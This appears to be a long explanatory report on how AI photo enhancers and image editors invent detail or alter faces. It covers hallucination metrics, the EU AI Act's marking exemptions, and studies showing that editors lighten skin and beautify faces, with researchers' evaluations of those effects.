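
Ryou and colleagues showed that standard measures of image quality are poor at detecting invented or lost detail. They had six generative upscalers restore 90 photos that had lost fifteen sixteenths of their pixels, and asked 200 people to rate how much detail the upscaler had invented or lost in each of the 540 results. Three standard measures, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, had correlations of 0.16, 0.01 and 0.08 with these ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

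Their own measure, VHA, uses an AI model that can read images. The model writes questions and short answers about the original, such as the text on a sign or the texture of a wall, and then estimates how well each answer fits the restored image. To catch added details, it also writes questions and answers about the restored image and checks them against the original. VHA reached a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings but took 101 seconds per pair of images. A small model trained to imitate it reached 0.66 and took 17 milliseconds.

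This is a large improvement, but more than half of the variation in people's ratings remains unexplained. VHA is also weakest on the details that matter most in portraits. Its correlation fell to 0.20 when it used only questions about colour, edges and texture, which would include freckles and skin tone. Its other questions cover scenes, objects and text, with no category for faces.

*Hallucination Score* uses a simpler method, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rates each restored image from 1 to 5 and explains its rating. On 276 images, the model's ratings differed from the average rating from 11 people by about as much as the individual people's ratings did. That makes it a usable substitute for one human rater, though people disagree a good deal about what counts as invented.

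Small errors are also hard to detect with an average over the whole image. A tooth that covers 60 by 60 pixels takes up 0.03 percent of a 12-megapixel portrait, so an enhancer can replace it and barely change the average. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) therefore examines medical scans patch by patch. The same approach would make sense for faces.

Developers can also use these measures in training. Ryou and colleagues retrained one upscaler to lower the score from their small model while keeping visual quality high. That score fell from 0.93 to 0.64, but the drop overstates the improvement because the upscaler had trained directly on the score. The full VHA score fell only from 1.02 to 0.95. Squared error fell by about 11 percent, and the quality rating rose slightly. Both could improve because the upscaler had not yet reached the limit that Blau and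 Michaeli described.

### Flagging it without the original

Someone looking at an enhanced photo usually has no sharp original to compare it with. They can partly check it by shrinking it to the input's size and seeing whether the two match. This catches details that contradict the input, but the white man's face that PULSE generated from a low-resolution photo of Obama would pass.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) measured how well false detail can be detected in restored brain scans. They inserted false structures into scans, so that they knew where the errors were, and trained a detector that uses only the degraded and restored scans. Its accuracy score is the chance that it ranks a scan with false detail above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 on false details that contradicted the input and 0.77 on those that fitted it. On the real output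 of three restoration models it scored 0.73, which is too low to rely on for any single image. Two experts who marked the false regions in 50 images by hand agreed only weakly with each other, so even the reference labels are uncertain. The published dataset contains only brain scans, so the detector may not work on portraits.

Restoration tools can also show viewers which parts of a picture to trust. In *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025) run an upscaler several times on the same input and measure how much each pixel varies. They then use photos with known originals to choose a cut-off that keeps the worst error among the trusted pixels below a set limit on average. This works even with a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) applies a related method to images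 from inside the body, rejecting pixels whose estimated error is too high.

The guarantee has limits that matter for photos of people. It holds on average over photos like those used to set the cut-off, so users can infer little from it about any one portrait. Adame and colleagues tested it on landscapes, buildings and food. If half of the photos used to set the cut-off were also in the upscaler's training data, the guaranteed limit on the error roughly doubles. In some of their examples, the untrusted area covers much of the picture. Marking that much is accurate, but a dating app is unlikely to show its users a profile photo with most of the face marked as unreliable.

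Iagaru and colleagues offer a way to estimate, from the degraded file, how much false detail even the best method might have to add. The estimate requires a good description of D, the process that degraded the image. Engineers have one for a brain scanner or a satellite, but usually not for a photo that has passed through a phone, a messaging app and two platforms. Storing the earlier version of the image makes the estimate unnecessary, and Masud and colleagues propose this for generative processing inside cameras. However, it cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

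## Where correction ends and alteration begins

Comparing an enhanced photo with the original shows how much the software changed, but somebody still has to decide which changes were corrections. People can disagree about what counts as a technical fault, such as whether grain is a flaw or a style. They can also disagree about what a recording shows. If software alters a woman's teeth in a portrait, some viewers may say it still shows her smiling, while others may say it no longer shows her own smile.

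Most attempts to separate corrections from alterations rely on one of five things: the technique, the number of changed pixels, the meaning of the picture, the depicted person's appearance, or the intent of whoever made the recording. Six edits make good test cases because people tend to disagree about them:

- removing noise from a dim photo
- colouring a black-and-white photo
- removing a passer-by from a holiday picture
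- combining the best faces from several group shots
- turning a speaker's eyes towards the camera
- adding teeth to a closed smile

### Generative or not

The simplest rule is to count every edit by a generative model as an alteration and every other edit as a correction. YouTube implied a similar rule when it denied using generative AI on Shorts. Software can apply this rule without judging the picture, because it can record which of its components ran. The rule also has a sound basis, since generative models add detail derived from other people's photos.

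But an edit can mislead people without any AI. In June 1994 *Time* darkened O. J. Simpson's police photograph, including his skin, and put it on its cover. *Newsweek* ran the undarkened photo on its cover that week, so readers could compare the two. Critics accused *Time* of making a Black murder suspect look more sinister. The reunion picture from earlier could also pass this test if the phone only cut and blended frames it had recorded.

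The rule also fails in the other direction, because a generative eraser that covers a dust spot with more blue sky has changed nothing a viewer would want to know about. Knowing which technique was used is mainly useful as a warning, since a generative tool can invent more when it goes wrong.

### How many pixels changed

Anyone who has both files can count the changed pixels and get the same answer, which helps in a dispute between a company and a user. A very large change is also a fair reason to look more closely at a picture.

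Harmless edits often change more pixels than serious ones. Suppose a 12-megapixel portrait is too dark, and software brightens every pixel by 20 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The mean squared error is 20 × 20 = 400. Now suppose the software instead redirects the person's eyes, changing every pixel in two 100-by-100 patches by 100 levels. Only 0.17 percent of the photo's pixels change, and the mean squared error over the whole photo is about 17, or 1/24 of the error from brightening.

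A company could give extra weight to pixels in faces, which would help with eyes and teeth, but it would then be judging which parts of a picture matter, so the count would no longer be neutral. Even a weighted count would miss a misleading crop, because cropping doesn't alter the pixels that remain. In January 2020 the Associated Press cropped the Ugandan climate activist Vanessa Nakate out of a photo from Davos, leaving four white activists, including Greta Thunberg. The agency said the photographer had cropped the picture for its composition, and later apologised.

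### Whether the meaning changes

An edit changes a picture's meaning if it would lead viewers to a different conclusion. This test comes closest to the reason most people care about edited photos, and it allows the same edit to count as an alteration in one picture but not in another. Removing a stranger from a beach photo usually misleads nobody, but it could mislead a court if police later use the photo to establish who was on the beach. Cropping out Nakate and darkening Simpson's photo count as alterations under this test, while ordinary noise removal does not.

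The beach example also shows why software would struggle to apply it. The eraser runs on the day of the holiday, and the police ask for the photo a year later. Whether a detail matters can depend on context that the software doesn't have, and sometimes nobody has it yet.

Whether an edit changes the meaning is also too coarse a test for portraits. Jeni Rubin, the Tinder user who found someone else's teeth in her profile photo, was a smiling woman in both versions. A stranger would probably have drawn the same conclusions from either. Unless a portrait's meaning includes exactly how the person looks, one of the edits that upset people most would pass this test.

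### Whether a person looks different

Tinder and Apple already use appearance as a limit for their tools, at least in their stated policies. The limit makes sense because small errors do the most harm in faces, and because the people depicted can check the result themselves, as Rubin did.

If a company applied this limit literally, it would rule out some useful corrections. Removing red-eye changes how a person's eyes look. A wide lens stretches faces near the edge of a group photo, and software that undoes the stretching changes the shape of those faces. Both edits make people look more like they did in person.

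A better version of the test would therefore compare the edited picture with how the person looked when the photo was taken, and treat the file as imperfect evidence of that. The software has only the file and the general facts engineers build into it, such as that human pupils don't glow red or how much a particular lens stretches a face. It can't use those facts to determine whether a dark line on a blurred cheek was a scar or a shadow.

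The comparison also has to include expression and gaze. In the reunion composite, the older brother's nose, skin and teeth are his own, but he was frowning when his brother smiled. However a company defines appearance, it will need a separate test for objects and places, because adding a gun to someone's hand doesn't change their face.

### What the maker intended

A YouTuber known as Mr. Bravo ran his videos through a video recorder to give them the grainy, washed-out look of 1980s VHS tape. In 2025 he complained on Reddit that YouTube's processing had made them look completely different from what he had uploaded, according to The Atlantic. Grain is one of the most common faults that enhancement software removes, but he had added it on purpose.

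The grain was part of the work only because he intended it, so the other tests mostly miss what was wrong here. YouTube denied using a generative model, the events in the videos stayed the same, and his complaint did not depend on anyone's face changing. The pixel count would have changed, but it would also have changed in a welcome clean-up of a dim bedroom clip.

Software can't determine intent from a file, so a platform has to ask the creator or leave the grain alone. Intent is also a poor guide to whether a picture misleads people. *Time* darkened its cover deliberately, and a speaker who turns on eye correction while reading from notes may mean to hide the reading. The woman at the reunion wanted both brothers to smile, but the older one didn't want that.

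These problems matter less if intent is used only to decide whether a platform should make an edit unasked. Mr. Bravo should have been able to refuse the clean-up even if it would not have misled any viewer. His refusal would not determine whether another edit that he wanted was honest.

### The six edits compared

The answers below assume that the maker asked to have the passer-by removed, the faces combined and the eyes moved, and that nobody asked for the change to the teeth.

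| Edit | Generative? | Pixels changed | Meaning | Person's appearance | Maker's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Sometimes | Nearly all, slightly | Same | Same, unless fine skin detail goes too | Violated if the grain was deliberate |
| Colouring a photo | Usually, with AI tools | Nearly all | Usually the same | Changed, because software guesses skin, hair and eye colour | Depends on why the photo was black and white |
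| Removing a passer-by | Usually, with AI tools | Few | Depends on the photo's use | Same for everyone who remains | Respected |
| Combining the best faces | Not necessarily | Few | Changed | Same features, different expression | Respected |
| Redirecting eyes | Usually | Very few | Depends on the setting | Changed | Respected |
| Adding teeth | Yes | Very few | Usually the same | Changed | Violated |

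Redirecting a speaker's eyes toward the camera is hard to classify because the same edit can correct a video or mislead its viewer. Nvidia's Broadcast software has offered this effect for webcams since 2023. During a video call, the camera usually sits above the screen, so a person who looks at the other speaker's face seems to be looking down. Turning the eyes up corrects for the camera's position, since the two people really were looking at each other. But the same effect can make someone who is reading a prepared statement falsely appear to be speaking freely to the viewer.

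Colouring is difficult because a black-and-white photo records how bright things were but not their hue. A red dress and a green one can come out as the same grey, so a program that colours the dress has to guess, much as an upscaler guesses at missing detail. People often accept these guesses. In April 2021 *Vice* published coloured portraits of prisoners whom the Khmer Rouge had photographed at the S-21 prison in Cambodia, where guards killed nearly all of them. The artist had also added smiles to some of the faces. Cambodia's culture ministry demanded that *Vice* take the pictures down, and it did. The colours may have been wrong in every portrait, but the smiles changed the recorded expressions of people facing death.

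None of the five tests is good enough alone. Meaning and appearance together catch most of the serious cases, provided that appearance includes expression and gaze. Intent adds a reason to leave a file alone when nobody has asked for a change. Technique and pixel count are easy to measure, so they are most useful for deciding which edits to examine more closely.

### The exceptions in the EU's AI Act

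European law also relies mainly on meaning and appearance. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to put machine-readable marks on the images, video, audio and text that their systems generate or manipulate. The Act exempts systems to the extent that they perform an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input or its semantics, meaning what it conveys. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

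The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the editing exceptions in points 90 to 92. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication with small changes to things like quality and format, without generating new content. It stops being standard when a material change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial must be judged case by case, based on the same three things and on factors such as the format and type of media.

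Under point 92, a provider whose tool can make both minor and major edits doesn't have to mark a picture that the tool changed only in a minor way. The duty therefore depends on how the tool changed each picture, and a company cannot determine whether it applies by classifying its whole app.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But in its summary, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference when they assess companies.

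### How the lists changed between May and July

The Commission illustrated these definitions with examples, many of which it changed after a public consultation. It published the draft on 8 May and invited comments until 3 June, according to its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026). The table compares the examples in the July text with those in the Commission's earlier *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026).

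| Edit | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | Exempt | Exempt if the meaning and substance stay the same |
| Sharpening | Exempt if limited | Exempt when it improves clarity |
| Lightening and darkening | Exempt if limited, mark if extreme | Exempt, but mark if extreme and the meaning changes |
| Colouring a black-and-white photo | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring faces | Mark | Exempt |
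| Deleting or obscuring backgrounds | Mark | Exempt |
| Removing objects or people | Mark | Mark if the meaning and substance change |
| Combining images | Mark | Mark if it changes how people, objects, events or facts appear |
| Changing body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |
| Replacing a face or substantially modifying it | Not listed separately | Mark |

The May draft required a mark on almost any edit that removed visible information. If someone used AI to blur strangers' faces in a street photo, usually to protect their privacy, the photo would have been marked as AI-manipulated. The draft also listed all composite images, which, read literally, could have included photos from any phone camera that used AI to merge its frames. The July version avoids both results by basing the decision on how the edit affected the picture's meaning.

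The change on colouring is harder to defend. The Commission may have reasoned that viewers know old photos were black and white, but someone who sees only the coloured version may have no reason to think the original lacked colour. The July text also requires a mark for changes to a person's skin colour, and a program must choose a skin colour whenever it colours a portrait. The sensible reading is that filling in a missing skin colour differs from changing a recorded one, but the Commission did not explain how the two examples fit together.

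Some of the exemptions also cover generated content. The July list includes "edge image completion" and filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio, which seem to describe tools like Apple's Extend. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in point 90 that standard editing does not involve generating new content. The list shows that the Commission did not sort edits by technique alone. The marking duty still applies only to AI systems, however, so Article 50(2) would not require a mark if *Time* darkened its Simpson cover by hand today.

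Point 90's definition of standard editing and the list also conflict over Mr. Bravo's grain. He added the grain deliberately as part of his videos' style, so removing it goes beyond standard editing under that definition. But the list exempts noise reduction as long as the meaning and substance stay the same, and it doesn't mention style or intent. A provider would probably follow the list because it is more specific and easier to apply.

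An exemption means only that the provider can leave out the mark. Blurring a face still alters the recording in the ordinary sense, because it no longer shows who was there. Article 50(2) also does not forbid any of the edits on the other list. It would allow a dating app to add teeth to users' profile photos if the app marked every edited photo, though other laws might well prohibit this.

### When the duty began

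Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act to give providers of systems already on the market before then until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Faegre Drinker, providers don't have to add marks to pictures generated before 2 August. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Regulators and courts have had little chance to test the lists because the extension for older systems has only just ended.

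The July document contains the approved content of a draft communication, and the Commission normally adopts such texts formally once translations are ready. The European Commission's web page for *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, has the text in English and 22 other languages, so formal adoption has probably taken place. The page still gives 20 July as the publication date and has no notice of any change to the lists.

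### YouTube's and Tinder's edits under the EU lists

YouTube ran its Shorts experiment in 2025, before the duty existed. If it repeated the experiment in Europe today, it could not claim to be merely hosting other people's videos. The European Commission notes in point 97 that very large platforms may count as providers where they build AI systems into their services, and YouTube was running its own software on the uploads. Calling that software "traditional machine learning" would not help much either, because the Act's definition of an AI system covers machine learning in general.

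YouTube would probably still not have to mark most of its changes. The ones it confirmed all match the exempt examples. Automatic upscaling is probably exempt too, since the list includes rescaling a video clip and filling in pixels for clarity. The warped ears some users reported are harder to classify. An ear that bends for a few frames may not amount to a substantial modification of a face, even if the person in the video can see it.

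Creators who were angry about the processing may find this unsatisfying, but they mainly objected that YouTube had changed their work without asking. Article 50(2) is meant to help viewers recognise artificial content and doesn't give uploaders a say over what a platform does to their files.

Tinder's tool made edits that the lists treat differently. Sharpening a blurry profile photo is exempt. Adding teeth to a closed mouth is probably a substantial facial modification, since it redraws the mouth and changes the person's expression. The reported skin lightening fits both an exempt example, lightening a photo, and one that needs a mark, changing a person's skin colour. A regulator could distinguish brightening the whole picture from lightening only the face. That rule would be workable, but a user whose skin came out several shades lighter might not care which method the software used.

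Tinder would also have trouble knowing which photos to mark. If the reports are right, photos with new teeth passed its automatic likeness check. To mark only the serious alterations, Tinder would need software that detects its own errors, and if it could do this reliably, it would do better to discard the bad edits.

The cautious choice for a provider is to mark every enhanced photo, which the Act permits. But the mark looks the same on a slightly brightened photo as on one with AI-generated teeth, so people learn less from it.

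### Skin smoothing and other open cases

The guidelines do not mention skin smoothing, although it is one of the most common edits to photos of people. Light smoothing might fall under the exemption for "other non-substantive edits for cosmetic and technical purposes", while heavy smoothing might be a substantial facial modification. The Commission does not say how to tell them apart, and many apps let users move gradually from one to the other with a slider.

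Portrait retouchers often remove a spot that would heal within a week but leave moles and scars. A provider could adopt this convention and treat the removal of lasting features as a substantial alteration. Removing the Tinder users' freckles would clearly count. The convention would be less useful for general smoothing, which slightly reduces both temporary and lasting features, including wrinkles that many people would be happy to lose.

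Redirected eyes are also missing from the lists. For an unrecorded live call, the provider may be able to use point 88, which can exempt content that people consume immediately, but only if marking is not technically feasible and viewers know that AI is changing what they see. For a recorded speech, the provider would have to decide whether changing only the eyes substantially modifies a face. The effect on viewers suggests that it can, at least when the edit hides that the speaker is reading.

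Whether removing a passer-by requires a mark also depends on how a provider reads the examples. A passer-by is a person, so removing him needs a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture. But he may also count as part of the background, which software can delete without a mark. The two readings lead to the same result for a holiday photo but may lead to different results for a photo of a protest or an accident, and a phone's eraser works the same way on all of them.

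Finally, the exceptions depend on how each system's output differs from its input, which may not be the original recording. A portrait can pass through a phone, an editing app, a messaging service, a dating app and a video platform. If each of the five removed 10 percent of the remaining skin detail, the last version would keep about 59 percent (0.9⁵) of the detail the camera recorded. Each company could reasonably call its own change minor, but measuring the total loss of 41 percent would require the first file.

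## How editing models change faces they were not asked to change

AI can change the person in a photo even when the photo isn't blurry. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes asking for a dog and also getting whiter teeth, smoother skin and sculpted cheekbones. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but researchers who tested image-editing models in 2026 found that most of them made unrequested changes.

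### Why an edit reaches the whole picture

An image-editing model usually generates a complete new picture, including the parts that should stay the same, whereas someone who retouches a photo by hand changes only the pixels under the brush.

Many current editors build on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple editing method called SDEdit, which adds noise to the original photo and then has the model remove it while following a new description. A strength setting controls how much noise is added, and it must be high enough for the edit to show but not so high that the original is lost.

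Noise hides fine detail first. Suppose a freckle covers nine pixels and is 10 brightness levels darker than the skin around it, and the noise typically shifts each pixel by 50 levels. Averaged over nine pixels, the noise is still about 17 levels (50/√9), enough to hide the freckle. The edge of the jaw might differ from the background by 60 levels along 400 pixels, where the averaged noise is only 2.5 levels (50/√400). So the model can recover the jaw from the noisy photo, but neither the photo nor an instruction such as "add a dog" provides enough information to determine whether there was a freckle.

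Other editors receive the original photo as an extra input and learn from before-and-after pairs which parts to copy. This can preserve much more, but the model still generates every pixel, and how well it copies a face depends on its training. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) notes that commercial editors routinely shift, rescale or re-crop the head, which they could not do if they left the original pixels in place. When an edit has a clear location, a developer can paste just the edited region onto the original photo.

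### Why the changes lean one way

The copying errors that people report mostly go in one direction, towards faces that are common in the training data or that people rated highly. If the errors were random, they would darken skin about as often as they lightened it and add as many wrinkles as they removed.

Models' tendency to produce common features may have helped turn a pixelated photo of Obama into an image of a white man. It can also override what a photo clearly shows. In the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, Jess, who has one arm, describes how ChatGPT kept giving her two arms or a prosthetic when she asked it to work from her own photo. Nearly everyone in a large collection of photos has two arms, so a model that relies too much on what is usual will add the second one.

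Editing models pull faces towards favoured looks because of how developers select and reward pictures. Some developers filter their training images with software that predicts how beautiful people would find each image. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that one widely used filter was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women and more likely to drop those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. After training, developers often tune a model further with a preference model, which predicts which of several pictures people would choose.

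Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested what people reward in such choices. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated. Half were real photos, so the researchers could compare real photos with each other and largely rule out differences in technical quality. People tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

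Preference models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues varied 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models they tested. Image generators tuned to raise these scores produced younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when prompted for an unattractive face.

These results concern faces that models generate from text, as do those in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026). Human raters in that audit found the faces from all 23 generators more attractive than photographs of real people, although no prompt had mentioned looks. The same tuning plausibly explains Smith's cheekbones, but an editing model also has her real face to copy, so the effect could be weaker.

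Some editing models also learn beautification directly. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), the training data for the Step1X editor included pairs of ordinary and beautified portraits. The training set in *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) has a "Human Beautification" task, whose examples include smoother skin and brighter eyes. Each pair comes with an instruction to beautify, so in principle the model learns to do it only on request, but it may also learn that edited portraits generally have smooth skin.

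Lighter skin is harder to explain. Mannering and colleagues varied 40 attributes, including pale skin, which was not among the five strongest correlates for any scoring model. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) found that when researchers altered photos of real faces, scoring models gave lower scores for any departure from the original pixels, but not for darker skin as such. But *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising generated images against two preference models made varied subjects converge on White ones. Both findings could be true, since repeated optimisation can magnify a preference too slight to notice in a single comparison, but they don't establish why editors lighten skin.

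### How likeness checks work, and what they ignore

Identity preservation is the degree to which a person's recognisable features survive an edit that was not meant to change them. The usual way to measure it is with a face-recognition network, which turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. ArcFace, the network that most of these studies use, produces 512 numbers per face. Researchers compute the embeddings a and b of the original and edited faces and take the cosine similarity:

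cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A check accepts the pair as one person if the score exceeds a chosen threshold, often around 0.6.

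*FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for facial expression edits, found that ArcFace similarity matched people's judgements of identity better than the other face measures tested.

But engineers train these networks to recognise a person across different photos, which requires ignoring the differences between those photos. Suppose the training set has two pictures of one woman, a passport photo with her mouth closed and a wedding photo of her laughing in bright sun. Training penalises the network if the two embeddings are far apart, so it learns to give little weight to visible teeth or how light her skin looks. If an enhancer then adds someone else's teeth to the passport photo and lightens her face, the result differs from the original in much the same ways as the wedding photo does, so the network accepts it. This may be how the photos Tinder users complained about passed the app's likeness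 check.

Two experiments support this explanation. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that networks trained only on greyscale faces matched colour photos essentially as well as networks trained in colour. A network that doesn't need colour to match faces is unreliable for detecting a changed complexion. *Envisage* (2026), a study of software that previews nose surgery, reports a similarity of 0.71 between patients' faces before and after the real operation. This is above the study's threshold of 0.65, so a check that accepts these surgical changes would probably also miss altered teeth.

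Raising the threshold would catch more of these edits, but it would also reject harmless ones, such as adding a new pair of glasses. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better likeness. In *MYSTIQUE* (2026), two recognition networks scored faces made by a face-swapping program as more similar to a person's photos than another real photo of that person was.

Researchers can measure skin tone separately. The CIELAB colour system describes a colour by its lightness L, its position a between green and red, and its position b between blue and yellow. The simplest measure of the difference between two colours is

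ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

If an edit changes a cheek from (45, 15, 20) to (55, 13, 18), the difference is √(100 + 4 + 4), or about 10.4. Darkening the cheek by the same amount would give the same number, so an auditor who cares about direction also has to report whether L rose or fell. If the wall behind the person also became 10 points lighter, the editor probably brightened the whole photo.

The remaining option is to show both pictures to people, or to a vision-language model (an AI model that can read images), and ask what changed. This can cover teeth, scars, apparent age and anything else someone thinks to ask about. But people disagree, and a model may be biased.

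### A realistic scan of the wrong eye

Developers often choose an editor's settings by how realistic the results look and how well they follow the instruction. Posada and colleagues showed that this can favour settings that lose the identity of the person in the image. They used 43,165 retinal scans from patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and edited scans to show the disease at a different point. The edited scans could help doctors visualise how a patient's eye might change, but only if they still show that patient's eye.

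The researchers compared SDEdit with two methods that tie the edit more closely to the original. All three produced high-quality scans with similar editing success. To check identity, the researchers trained a network to tell whether two scans came from the same eye, and they asked four clinically trained readers to judge 240 pairs each without knowing which method made them. When SDEdit was tuned only for realism and editing success, readers said more often than not that its output showed a different eye. Readers did about as well on the other two methods' edits as on pairs of real scans.

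The realism score did not reflect this because it compares a whole set of generated scans with a set of real ones, so a convincing scan of somebody else's eye scores well. When the researchers also considered identity in choosing the settings, they settled on weaker edits for two of the methods. These kept much more of the original eye, with little loss of realism or editing success.

The study used a medical image model, so its rates don't carry over to phone apps, but its explanation seems relevant to portraits. Earlier work on medical editing mostly used chest X-rays, where the shape of the ribs and heart makes patients easy to tell apart. Identifying a patient from an image of the eye depends on subtler details, such as blood vessels and the thickness of the retina's layers. A face has both kinds of features. Jaw shape and eye spacing usually survive an edit, and recognition networks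 rely heavily on them, while freckles and faint scars are more like the blood vessels.

### Skin lightening in three open-weight editors

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing models preserve some people's looks better than others'. The study used 20 instructions and 84 portraits from a public dataset, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Ten instructions gave the person an occupation, such as senior executive, surgeon or cleaner. The other ten suggested vulnerability or ageing, for example by showing the person as a wheelchair user or thirty years older. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

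The researchers ran every instruction on every portrait in FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, three open-weight editors that anyone can download. This produced 84 × 20 × 3 = 5,040 pictures. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each picture with its original and used five-point scales to rate edit success and changes in skin tone, race, gender and age.

Depending on the editor, 62 to 71 percent of the outputs had lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for White people. In one case, an editor instructed to present a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive also changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and altered the texture of her hair.

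The 44 percent for White portraits suggests that part of the effect is unrelated to race. For instance, executive portraits usually have bright studio lighting, and an editor that imitates it will lighten anyone. But lighting would not easily explain changes in facial features. The next table gives the percentage of outputs whose scores indicated at least an ambiguous change in apparent race.

| Person in the original | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
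|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Black | 6.7 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| East Asian | 5.4 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| Indian | 8.8 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Latino | 14.2 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |

Portraits of white people had the lowest rate in all three editors. The order of the other groups varies by editor and probably means little, because each group had only 12 portraits.

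Editors sometimes made the opposite error and returned a picture with little or none of the requested change. This happened in 22 percent of Step1X-Edit's outputs, 6 percent of FLUX.2-dev's and 3 percent of Qwen-Image-Edit's. An editor that does nothing preserves identity perfectly, so a low rate of unwanted change is a good result only if the editor also did what the user asked.

### Describing the person in the prompt

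Seo and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no access to the model. A vision-language model described seven visible features of the person, including skin tone, nose, lips and hair, and the researchers placed this description before the instruction. One description began, "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". They avoided racial labels, which might have triggered the stereotypes they were trying to prevent.

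On FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most drift, race-change scores fell by 1.48 points for Black people's portraits, 1.23 for Indian people's and only 0.06 for White people's, which had little drift to begin with. Descriptions also weakened the requested edits, lowering edit success by an average of 0.43 points on the five-point scale.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Human raters also saw less drift with the descriptions. But the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87, which is larger than should be possible. FLUX.2-dev's average race-change score was 1.62 before the remedy, and the scale starts at 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. The reductions may come from a subset of portraits that had changed more than usual, and if so, a typical portrait would improve less.

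Even if the remedy works well, it is odd to make a Black woman describe her own skin to get an edit that a White man gets by default. The researchers make a similar point and argue that editing models should preserve such features unless the user asks to change them.

### How far to trust the lightening figures

The researchers asked 30 people to check 1,000 of the pictures, half of them made with the added descriptions, with three people rating each. The raters also found significant racial differences in skin-tone change, but they saw much less lightening overall. On the 500 pictures made without descriptions, the AI models' average scores for the three editors were 3.64, 3.46 and 3.59, on a scale where 3 means no change. The people's averages were 3.22, 3.18 and 3.19, so the average shift they saw was only a third to two fifths as large.

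The scoring method probably inflated the 62 to 71 percent as well. When the two AI models differed by one point, the researchers averaged their scores and rounded up, so a 3 and a 4 counted as lighter, but a 2 and a 3 counted as unchanged. The scoring prompt also told the models the race of the person in the original, which could have influenced their scores. The rounding is unlikely to explain the racial gap because it applied to every group alike, and the human ratings independently support the gap.

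The instructions were stress tests, and some were requests few people would make, such as showing the person as an airport security supervisor. Ordinary requests may cause less drift. Seo and colleagues present their rates as diagnostic evidence, not as estimates of how often users encounter the problem, and they decline to attribute it to the training data or the models' design.

Their extra test of gender stereotypes provides weaker evidence. Two of the editors made people's apparent gender match the stereotype for an occupation in 84 and 86 percent of cases. But many of the prompts contained "he" or "she", so an editor that changed the person's gender may have been following the instruction.

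### Commercial editors

Most people use closed editors, whose models outsiders cannot inspect. In November 2026, Ilyosbekov tested five configurations of these editors: two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3. The task was to preview cosmetic surgery on the jaw and neck or on the nose. The main failure Ilyosbekov had observed was "generic beautification", meaning smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes, so every prompt told the model not to apply beauty filters, smooth skin or remove wrinkles.

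Although the editor was told not to beautify people, some outputs had fewer wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes when the prompt asked only for a change to the jaw and neck. Across all the edits, the median colour difference was 6.6 in the region the prompt asked to change and 3.1 in the part of the face that should have stayed the same.

Ranking the models by face similarity alone would have been misleading. FLUX 3 had the highest median score, 0.86, partly because it returned nearly unchanged photos when asked for the jaw edit. The more heavily edited of the two GPT Image versions had the lowest, 0.76. All eight outputs that scored below 0.6 were nose edits, which required some change to the face.

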